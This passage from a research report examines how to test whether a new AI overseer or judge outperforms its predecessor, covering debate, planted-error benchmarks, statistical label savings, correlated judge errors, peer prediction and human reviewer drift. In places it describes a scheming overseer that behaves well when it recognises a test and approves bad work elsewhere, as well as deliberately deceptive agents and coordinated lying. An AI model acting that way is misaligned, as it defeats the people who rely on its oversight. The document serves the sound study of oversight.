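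Newer experiments with human judges favour debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a rise from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and no improvement with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in an earlier study of human judges to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

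AI judges vary more. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, two models started at about 85%. Debate raised GPT-5.2 to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two advisers work through their disagreement instead of competing. On average, it scored 6.3% higher than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% lower with two stronger ones. A method that suits the old overseer may therefore not suit its replacement, so developers have to test each judge with the method it will use.

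### Planted errors

Testers can also create their own ground truth by introducing errors at known places in a piece of work. They then count how often the overseer finds the errors.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used planted errors to train and test CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. To make the bugs harder to find, OpenAI asked the contractors to check that an existing AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. Human reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience then spent about 50 minutes on each program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

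The team also tested CriticGPT on bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's ordinary output. Neither set is representative. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find, but they differed from the mistakes a model naturally makes. The second set contained only natural bugs that a person had spotted, so neither set included natural errors that people always miss.

Some evidence suggests that the skill carried over. CriticGPT checked answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without CriticGPT, a second reviewer gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT flagged, and its criticism may have influenced the people who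 read it.

Later tests show that the score depends heavily on what the testers plant. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) used 24 medical models with planted flaws. The AI auditor found the flaw in 23 of them, and the one it missed had the smallest effect of its kind. A simple audit script found all 24. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI peer review on 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best system reported only 27% of the errors. It mentioned some of the others in its working notes but left them out of the final review.

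An overseer can also notice an error without giving it enough weight. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), AI graders marked the original version of a project and seven copies, each with a different planted error. The original averaged 95%. Fabricated data was the only error that lowered the mark substantially. The other six included a headline that misstated the project's main finding.

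A planted-error test also needs clean items, since an overseer that objects to everything would find every planted error. The 100-error benchmark in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) doesn't measure false alarms, which can be a serious problem. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to look for planted errors in academic papers, and it confidently reported some that weren't in any of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel". McAleese and colleagues found that critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, though people working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone.

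The planted errors need checking too. For *Tampered ML* (2026), human reviewers see an original experiment design next to a damaged one and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it is real and important. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) includes some errors that a reviewer can find only by looking at a paper's figures, so an overseer that reads only the text could not find them.

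### Why judge accuracy can mislead

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods. A judge that believes everything an AI system tells it will be 90% accurate if the system is truthful 90% of the time, even though the judge provides no oversight.

They propose the *agent score difference* (ASD) instead. An agent argues for the true answer in one run and for a false answer in another. Let *T* be the probability the judge gives to the true answer in the first run, and *F* the probability it gives to the false answer in the second. Then:

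ASD = log *T* − log *F*

If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from different runs. A positive score means the agent does better by telling the truth than by lying, and a negative score means the opposite.

The table compares this judge with one that believes everything. The first three rows show the average probability each gives to the correct answer.

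| How often the agent tells the truth | Judge that believes everything | Judge with *T* = 0.8, *F* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 44% |
| **ASD** | **0** | **0.29** |

The credulous judge looks better when the agent is mostly honest and much worse when the agent often lies. ASD is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how often the agent lies. A developer could use ASD to compare two overseers by testing both with the same agents and questions.

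Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a variant of ASD equal to 2(*T* − *F*), which ranges from −2 to 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, and the judge without help scored 1.24. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser, scored 0.28 to 0.37, far below the judge without help.

ASD still requires known answers, and the agents lied only because the experimenters told them to. A system that lies for its own reasons might lie differently. ASD is also an average, so it can hide rare cases where a dangerous lie succeeds. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work also look at a method's worst scores.

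### Replaying a run with and without the overseer

Sometimes an overseer has to stop a mistake while another system is working. To measure how well it does this, experimenters need to know what would have happened without it.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates the back office of an online shop, where AI agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. The software can restore any earlier moment exactly, and a program, rather than a person or AI judge, checks whether the agent completed its task.

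The supervisor, an AI model, follows a recorded run without knowing how it ends. Before each irreversible action, it can let the agent proceed or replace that action with another, but it can intervene only once. The agent then continues from that point five times with the supervisor's action and five times with its own original action. Each intervention also costs 5 points:

net score = success rate with the intervention − success rate without it − 5 points

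If the agent succeeds in four out of five continuations with the intervention and one out of five without it, the supervisor scores 80 − 20 − 5 = 55. A supervisor that never intervenes scores 0.

Five supervisors watched 87 runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Supervisor | Net damage prevented (points) | Intervened in failing runs | False alarms in succeeding runs | Right about whether to intervene |
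|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 91% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 97% |

All five overseers intervened in almost every failing run, so the large differences in damage prevented came mostly from when they intervened and what they did. A test that measured only whether they intervened in the right runs would have ranked Gemini 3.8 Flash fourth instead of first.

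False alarms did almost no harm in this environment, because the agent usually completed its task anyway. They might do much more harm elsewhere. The ranking is also uncertain, since only three of the ten pairwise differences between supervisors were statistically significant.

One agent produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failed ones, so a supervisor might have scored well just by recognising that agent's style. Canale and Soulis checked for this by adding successful runs from the other agents. The supervisors raised false alarms 8% of the time on those agents' successes and 18% of the time on the first agent's, the opposite of what relying on style would produce.

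### Does the better model make the better overseer?

Among the four judges that Kenton and colleagues tested, the more generally capable models tended to be better judges. The link is less clear in Canale and Soulis's results. They don't give an independent measure of general ability for their five supervisors, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, was statistically tied with the best one.

GPT-6.1 Sol is the clearest exception. In a separate test, models saw a whole failed run and chose one action to correct it. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the agent's success rate by 45.2 points, which put it among the best. As a live supervisor on the same runs, it raised the rate by only 30.6 points, before any deduction for intervening. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

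In the same after-the-fact test, the flagship models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came 8th and 12th out of 13. These rankings are weak evidence that general ability doesn't matter, because none of the differences between models was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and raising the effort improved Claude Haiku 5.5 by 15.2 points. Effort may have affected the live test too, where the top two models wrote about six to nine times as much per decision as GPT-6.1 Sol.

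Training a model for the job can also matter more than its size. The best reviewer in the *ProReviewer* test used a model with 8 billion parameters and beat a system built on a model with 397 billion. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable successor will be a better overseer, even on tasks with known answers.

### When a good score carries over

Suppose a new overseer beats the old one on a test with known answers. To conclude that it will also do better on tasks nobody can grade, a developer has to assume that the test resembles those tasks in several ways.

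The mix of planted errors has to be similar to the mix in real work. Suppose the predecessor catches 85% of coding slips and 70% of design flaws, while the successor catches 95% of slips but only 40% of design flaws. If 90% of the planted errors are slips, the successor catches 89.5% of all errors and the predecessor 83.5%. If real work contains equal numbers of both, the predecessor catches 77.5% and the successor 67.5%. A developer who knows the real mix can correct for this difference, but not for a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

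The capability gap has to be similar too. Items with known answers leave out the hardest cases, because someone has to be able to settle them. Kenton and colleagues' results show that the same method can help or harm depending on how the judge compares with the debaters. Canale and Soulis used small models as agents, which made honest mistakes. A supervisor that handles them well might not handle a more capable agent that is trying to hide something.

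The overseer also has to behave the same way during the test as in real use. It may not if it saw the answers in training or can tell that an error was planted. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models struggled, but larger ones did steadily better. A scheming overseer that recognised a test could work carefully during it and approve bad work elsewhere.

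All of these assumptions are less likely to hold for a more capable successor. It is more likely to recognise the test, and developers want it for work that is too hard for its predecessor, where they have the fewest known answers. Tests also stop being informative as models improve. The first version of the benchmark in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* was so easy that models reached top scores immediately, and its creator had to start deleting text from papers to make subtler errors. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, but 210 first attempts at their tasks produced only three repeatable failures, none stable enough to use.

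CriticGPT's success outside code is one piece of evidence for transfer, but people could still check the answers on those tasks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4% after debate, but the increase was not close to statistically significant.

### Rejecting a bad successor

Known-answer tests are still useful for rejecting bad successors, because interpreting a failure requires fewer assumptions than interpreting a pass. If a successor misses security holes that its predecessor reliably finds, and the same kind of hole occurs in real code, that is a good reason not to use it for that job, however well it would do on problems beyond human understanding.

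The number of items needed depends on how rare a failure the developer wants to detect. Suppose a successor misses 10% of a certain kind of hole. The chance that it finds all 29 in a random sample is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%, so a rule that allows no misses would reject it more than 95% of the time. Detecting a successor that misses 1% with the same certainty would take 299 holes. The rule also rejects some good candidates, since a successor that misses only 1% would fail the 29-hole test about a quarter of the time.

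A successor may also lose marks for finding real flaws that the answer key omits. For example, it may object to a supposedly clean patch because of a flaw that nobody planted. McAleese and colleagues report that contractors occasionally rated an AI critique as more helpful or comprehensive than their own description of the bug they had inserted. Testers should therefore examine the disputed items before they reject a successor, and this requires someone who can understand its objections.

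## What can a weaker evaluator measure with few correct answers or none?

An evaluator with no answer key for an overseer's work can still compare two overseers with a few hundred expert verdicts, or labels. Methods that use fewer labels, or none, need assumptions in place of the missing answers. Those assumptions are most doubtful when the new overseer is more capable than its evaluator.

### Labelling only the disagreements

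When the predecessor and the successor give yes-or-no verdicts on the same random sample of patches, only the patches they disagree on affect the difference in their accuracy, as with the FDA's two medical tests. The experts can therefore skip the rest.

Each item scores +1 if the successor corrected its predecessor, −1 if it made a new mistake, and 0 if the two agreed. The average score is the gain in accuracy, *g*. If the overseers disagree on a share *d* of the items, the scores have variance *d* − *g*², and the average over *n* items has a standard error of √((*d* − *g*²)/*n*).

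Take the earlier example of 12% disagreement, and suppose the true gain is 2 points, because the successor corrects 7% of the verdicts and spoils 5%. By convention, a gain is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance (80% power) of reaching that threshold, the true gain must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. This gives

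*n* = 2.8² × (*d* − *g*²) ÷ *g*² = 7.84 × 0.1196 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 2,340

Both overseers have to judge the same 2,340 or so items, but experts need to label only the roughly 280 on which the overseers disagree. If evaluators instead tested a 90% accurate predecessor and a 92% accurate successor on separate random samples, they would need about 3,200 items for each overseer and expert labels for all 6,400.

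| True gain (with 12% disagreement) | Items both overseers judge | Disagreements to label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,400 | 1,130 |
| 2 points | 2,340 | 280 |
| 4 points | 580 | 70 |

These figures apply to one test on fresh items. Reusing the items to test later successors would make the result less trustworthy. An evaluator who wants to know how accurate either overseer is, not just which is better, also has to label a random sample of the items on which the two agree.

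The calculation assumes that the experts are right. If they pick the wrong side in a random 20% of the disagreements, the measured gain shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, and the evaluator needs about 780 labels instead of 280.

More labels don't help if the experts' mistakes favour one overseer over the other. Suppose the experts share some of the predecessor's blind spots and wrongly reject a quarter of the successor's corrections. The 7 points of corrections then look like 5.25, and the 5 points of new mistakes look like 6.75. A successor that is 2 points better appears 1.5 points worse, and a bigger sample would make evaluators more confident of the wrong answer.

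### Correcting cheap verdicts with a few labels

Expert labels are expensive, so evaluators want to replace most of them with an AI judge's verdicts. Debiasing lets them use many of these cheap verdicts without the judge's bias carrying over into the results.

For example, an AI judge might check 10,000 of an overseer's verdicts and mark 85% of them correct. Experts check a random 200 of these verdicts and find 78% correct, while the judge marked 84% of the same 200 correct. On this sample the judge was 6 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 85 − 6 = 79%. In general:

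estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert label − judge's mark) on the small set

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Its estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the bias appears in both terms and cancels out. But a bad judge can make the estimate less precise. If its marks have little to do with the experts' labels, the correction varies a lot from one small sample to the next, and evaluators might do better with the expert labels alone. They can avoid this by giving the judge's marks less weight, down to zero if the marks are useless.

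In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculate how many expert labels debiasing can save. If the judge's marks have correlation ρ with the experts' labels, then even with unlimited marks and the best weighting, an evaluator needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as it would using labels alone to get the same precision. When ρ is 0.5, it needs 75% as many.

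### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem applies when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it evaluates. This is usual when a new model is better than all the older ones. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many items it marks.

The theorem assumes that each output is either right or wrong, that the experts label a random sample, and that the estimate must be right on average without prior knowledge of how the judge errs. It also assumes that judging an output is about as hard as producing it, so that accuracy at the two tasks is comparable.

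Dorner and colleagues first show that the weighted estimate reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, the statistical limit on how precise any unbiased estimate can be. No other unbiased method can therefore do better, and the saving depends only on ρ². The value of ρ² depends on three numbers: the system's accuracy, the share of its correct outputs that the judge accepts, and the share of its wrong outputs that the judge rejects. Dorner and colleagues then use calculus to show that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 under the condition.

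For example, suppose an overseer gives 1,000 verdicts and 100 are wrong. The judge is also 90% accurate, so it makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, its mistakes are all false alarms, so it flags all 100 wrong verdicts and 100 correct ones. This gives ρ² = 0.44, a saving of 44%. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong verdicts and raises 50 false alarms, the saving is only 20%. The judge's flags are never very informative because it makes as many mistakes as the overseer.

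The limit is even lower if the evaluated system is right wherever the judge is right. On yes/no questions, the judge then marks the system wrong wherever only the system is right, and overlooks all the system's real mistakes. In this case, the judge can save at most 11% of the labels. Without debiasing, it would rank a set of such better systems in reverse order.

Savings in practice were often well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues used leading models of the time as judges on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and MT-Bench, which tests how well models follow instructions. The judges could save less than half the labels in every case except when they judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes/no mark helped, but a judge weaker than the evaluated model still saved less than half. Dorner and colleagues report that in earlier studies, debiasing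 rarely helped more than adding 50% more labels would have, which is equivalent to needing a third fewer labels.

Evaluators can save more when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, the limit on savings rises from one half to seven-eighths. This is less likely to help with overseers, because checking a yes/no verdict mostly means reaching a verdict on the same item.

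The theorem concerns the accuracy of one system. Dorner and colleagues also derive the best weights for estimating the difference between two systems, but they prove no such limit for that case. An evaluator can still apply the theorem by treating the disagreements as a separate task. In the example above, the successor is right on 7 of every 12 disagreements, or 58%. If a third AI judge settles no more than 58% of them correctly, it can save at most one-seventh of the labels, or 40 of the 280, according to the formula in the proof.

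A judge that correctly settled 75% of the disagreements, whichever overseer was right, would save about 24% of the labels, and one that correctly settled 90% would save about 63%. The saving depends on the judge's accuracy on the disagreements, which may be far lower than its overall accuracy. If the successor is the most capable system available, evaluators may have no judge that can correctly settle nearly all of its disagreements with its predecessor.

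### What bounds on a judge's errors add

The limit applies only to methods that are right on average. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept some bias in return for more precision. Their method uses the relation between a system's failure rate and the share of its outputs that a judge flags:

share flagged = hit rate × failure rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − failure rate)

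The hit rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags. If the judge flags 20% of the outputs, its hit rate is between 80% and 90%, and its false-alarm rate is between 5% and 10%, then the failure rate must be between 12.5% and 20%. If those bounds are wrong, this range can miss the true failure rate. For example, if the hit rate were 85% and the false-alarm rate were 15%, the failure rate would be about 7%.

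Shen and colleagues calculate the bounds from the small labelled set, as ranges that contain the judge's true error rates with 75% probability. They then look for the failure rate that best fits all the data while keeping the judge's error rates within those bounds. In their tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

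Mean squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is equivalent to adding about 10% more labels. Evaluators might gain more if they already had tight bounds from another source. But Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can vary widely between the models it evaluates. Bounds measured on the predecessor's verdicts may therefore be wrong for the successor's.

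### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Without any labels, an estimate of accuracy has to rest on an assumption about how overseers err.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the classic method for estimating judges' error rates without knowing the correct answers. It starts with a guess at those answers, such as the majority verdict, and uses that guess to estimate how often each judge errs. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Its main assumption is that judges err independently.

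Three judges are enough to show how this can work. Let a judge's skill be *c* = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect judge. If two judges err independently, and each errs equally often on good and bad items, then

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = *c*₁ × *c*₂

Suppose judges A and B agree on 68% of items, and each agrees with C on 74%. The product of A's and B's skills is then 0.36, and the product of C's skill with either of theirs is 0.48. C's skill squared is 0.48 × 0.48 ÷ 0.36 = 0.64, so its skill is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 80% for both A and B. It requires no correct answers, but it assumes that the judges do better than chance and err independently.

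Now suppose A and B are still 80% accurate but have a blind spot in common. They are both wrong on 13% of the items instead of the 4% that independence would produce. Their rate of agreement rises to 86%, and the estimates change:

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if A and B share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 78% |

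The method now ranks C, the best judge, last. If A were the predecessor, B another model with the same blind spot, and C a more capable successor, an evaluator who trusted these estimates would reject C.

A low rate of agreement shows that at least one overseer is often wrong, even if their errors aren't independent. If two overseers disagree on 30% of yes/no items, at least one of them is wrong on each of those items. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 30%, so at least one overseer is wrong on 15% or more of all items. Even complete agreement doesn't guarantee that either is accurate.

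*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested agreement-based methods on nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people. A majority vote of the judges was 72.0% accurate. If the judges had made errors at the same rates but independently, the vote would have been about 94% accurate. Dawid and Skene's method was 70.7% accurate, slightly worse than the simple vote. On three other datasets, it closed at most about a tenth of the gap between the simple vote's accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors.

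All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of the wrong verdicts may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But the judges' mistakes were just as strongly correlated on a task with a clearer answer key, picking the better of two answers.

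### Are the mistakes of AI judges becoming more alike?

Kohli expresses the cost of correlated errors as an effective number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6 votes. This number measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, but doesn't predict how accurate its vote will be. Kohli's panel was never clearly better than its best member. However, *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI models to check product data for online shops, found that a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every individual judge, although it was worth only about 2.6 votes.

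The problem seems to get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compared 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. Two models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so the paper measured only agreement beyond what accuracy would produce by chance. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and the paper doesn't settle on a cause.

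They also found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to the judge's own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. An evaluator that resembles the predecessor may therefore mark down a successor for making different mistakes, or for avoiding mistakes that the evaluator and predecessor share.

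In a later test with much newer judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each judge was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models that were 66% accurate on average. Using models from different companies didn't reduce the correlation much. Among all the leading models tested, errors were about as correlated across providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

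Part of that correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 4% of the key is wrong, and the judges are really 95% accurate and err independently. They would usually be marked wrong together on the mislabelled items, so they would appear 91% accurate with an error correlation of about 0.40. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by flipping up to 10% of the answers at random, which hardly changed the correlation. But they ran that test on their main panel of small open models, which make far more mistakes than one would expect in the key. On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of answers, the three leading models again had highly correlated errors (0.60). However, they matched the key only 71% of the time, so some of their shared "errors" there may also be disagreements with the key rather than mistakes.

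Leading models and small open models had nearly independent errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding the five open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was 91.5% accurate, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%. Weaker judges add independent evidence, but they are wrong more often, and probably most often on the difficult items an evaluator needs to settle.

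Correlated errors can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. Ten judges voting on 100 items produce 1,000 votes, but there are still only 100 separate items. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote as independent, a test on one type of question found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when they treated each item as one observation. The sample sizes at the start of this section also refer to items, so asking more judges about the same 280 disagreements doesn't reduce the number that need labels.

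### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction is designed to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. It comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules affect people's incentives. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question. A third, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after seeing the source's. The expert can be much weaker than the other two. The source's score is

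log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose the question is what is wrong with a patch, and the expert assigns a 30% chance to the target naming a particular flaw. After the source describes that flaw, the expert raises its estimate to 60%. If the target then names the flaw, the source scores log(0.6 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.69. An empty answer would have left the estimate at 30% and scored 0, and a misleading answer that lowered it to 15% would have scored −0.69. All the models take turns as source and target, and they are ranked by their scores.

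Qiu and colleagues build on an established theorem that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related. No model can then raise its expected score by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives the models a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided there are enough participants and experts and their beliefs come from the same population.

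In this theorem, an honest answer is one that the model believes, which need not be correct. Suppose all the reviewers but one have the same blind spot and call a dangerous patch safe. Before seeing any answers, the expert thinks there is an 80% chance that a given reviewer will say "safe". Another reviewer who says "safe" raises this to 90% and scores log(0.9 ÷ 0.8), or 0.12. The one reviewer who correctly says "unsafe" lowers it to 60% and scores −0.29. A more capable reviewer could score higher by explaining the flaw and why the others would miss it, since that would help the expert predict their answers. It can't do this if it can only answer "safe" or "unsafe".

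Peer prediction can also miss coordinated lying. If every model swapped "safe" and "unsafe", and the experts knew about the swap, the answers would predict one another just as well and receive the same scores. Peer prediction can expose an overseer whose answers carry no information about what independent reviewers find, but it can't show that the reviewers as a group are right.

Experiments with peer prediction are encouraging for weak evaluators. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked against models more than 100 times larger than the judge. Qiu and colleagues also retrained an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious training had made less truthful, using rewards based on the predictions of a 0.135-billion-parameter model. This restored most of the lost truthfulness. However, the experimenters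 had correct answers to confirm that the method had worked, and the deception came from training designed to produce it. A group of models that all learned the same false belief would be a harder test.

*Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction* (2019) studies the related problem of learning which experts to trust when the only feedback is their assessments of one another. The method's guarantees require additional assumptions, including a gap between the best expert and the next best. An overseer and its replacement may be too close in reliability to satisfy that assumption.

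### Catching contradictions

An evaluator who can't tell whether a verdict is correct may still notice that two verdicts can't both be. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use this to test models whose decisions people can't grade. They look for violations of simple logical rules, and found some in all three areas they tested:

- A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent.
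- GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse again over time, which a record can't do.
- An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the experimenters added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

In each case a person could see that something was wrong without being a better chess player, forecaster or judge than the model.

An evaluator could test a code reviewer by checking whether its verdicts are consistent. The reviewer's verdict on a patch's security shouldn't change if someone renames the variables. If it prefers patch A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Adding a known security hole should never turn a rejection into an approval. These checks need no expert labels, and they work on patches that are too hard for the evaluator to judge. But the rules behind them must be sound. For example, a reviewer that also assesses readability could reasonably change its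 verdict when the variable names change.

Contradictions also help the evaluator decide which verdicts experts should check, because at least one of the verdicts involved must be wrong. But the share of contradictions sets only an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose an evaluator puts the same yes/no question to each overseer in two equivalent forms. The predecessor contradicts itself on 8% of these pairs and the successor on 2%. The predecessor's accuracy on the test is then at most 96% and the successor's is at most 99%. Their true accuracies could still be 90% and 80%, if the successor makes the same mistakes in both forms. Consistency doesn't show that an overseer is accurate, because an overseer with a firm false belief will pass every check that its belief doesn't violate.

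## Do human overseers improve or drift, and how would anyone know?

The comparisons described so far treat each overseer as fixed. But a human reviewer can judge quite differently after two years in the same job, which amounts to replacing the overseer without anyone deciding to. Reviewers may become stricter or more lenient, and their idea of good work may change as they see more work. They may also come to rely on AI advice and lose some of the skill they had before receiving it.

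### Strictness and criteria

A change in strictness, which examiners call severity, is the simplest of these. A reviewer with a growing backlog might start approving borderline patches, and one who has just missed a serious bug might start rejecting them. A reviewer who becomes stricter might, for example, go from approving 90% of good patches and 20% of bad ones to approving 80% of the good and 10% of the bad.

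| Share of patches that are bad | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 82% |
| 50% | 85% | 85% |
| 80% | 82% | 88% |

The reviewer changes in the same way in every row, so judging whether the change is an improvement requires knowing how much of the work is bad.

Graders' criteria can change within an hour. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners grade a language model's attempts to pick out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. But one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output just to be consistent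 with earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift", but some of it may be improvement. A person who notices an unforeseen kind of mistake and adds a rule against it is probably getting closer to what they wanted all along. Relaxing "all" to "most" is more worrying if people do it because the model often fails, since the standard then depends on the system under review.

The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the grading tool, so it can't show whether criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues suspect that they don't, because people adapt their criteria to the model's outputs, and a new model produces different ones. They suggest asking people to grade earlier outputs again after a criterion changes, so that every output is judged by the same criterion.

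### Relying on AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on how these biases affect people who check an AI system's answers. In both, the AI was right on 75% of the questions, which covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

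In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions each, then discussed them with a chatbot and could change their answers. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both options. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's original answers. The arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy. They seemed to help when the AI was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

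The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also got AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

The suggestions didn't help. Accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without, and in the first wave of participants, the group with suggestions did significantly worse. More surprisingly, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, whose members earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The paper suggests that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for *any* of the AI's claims.

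That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. For some of the questions, a non-expert's search may simply lead to the wrong answer. A fair test would compare these people with others who did the same research without seeing the AI's answer first. One such group scored 73%, but it had only ten members and was not part of the randomised comparison. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers.

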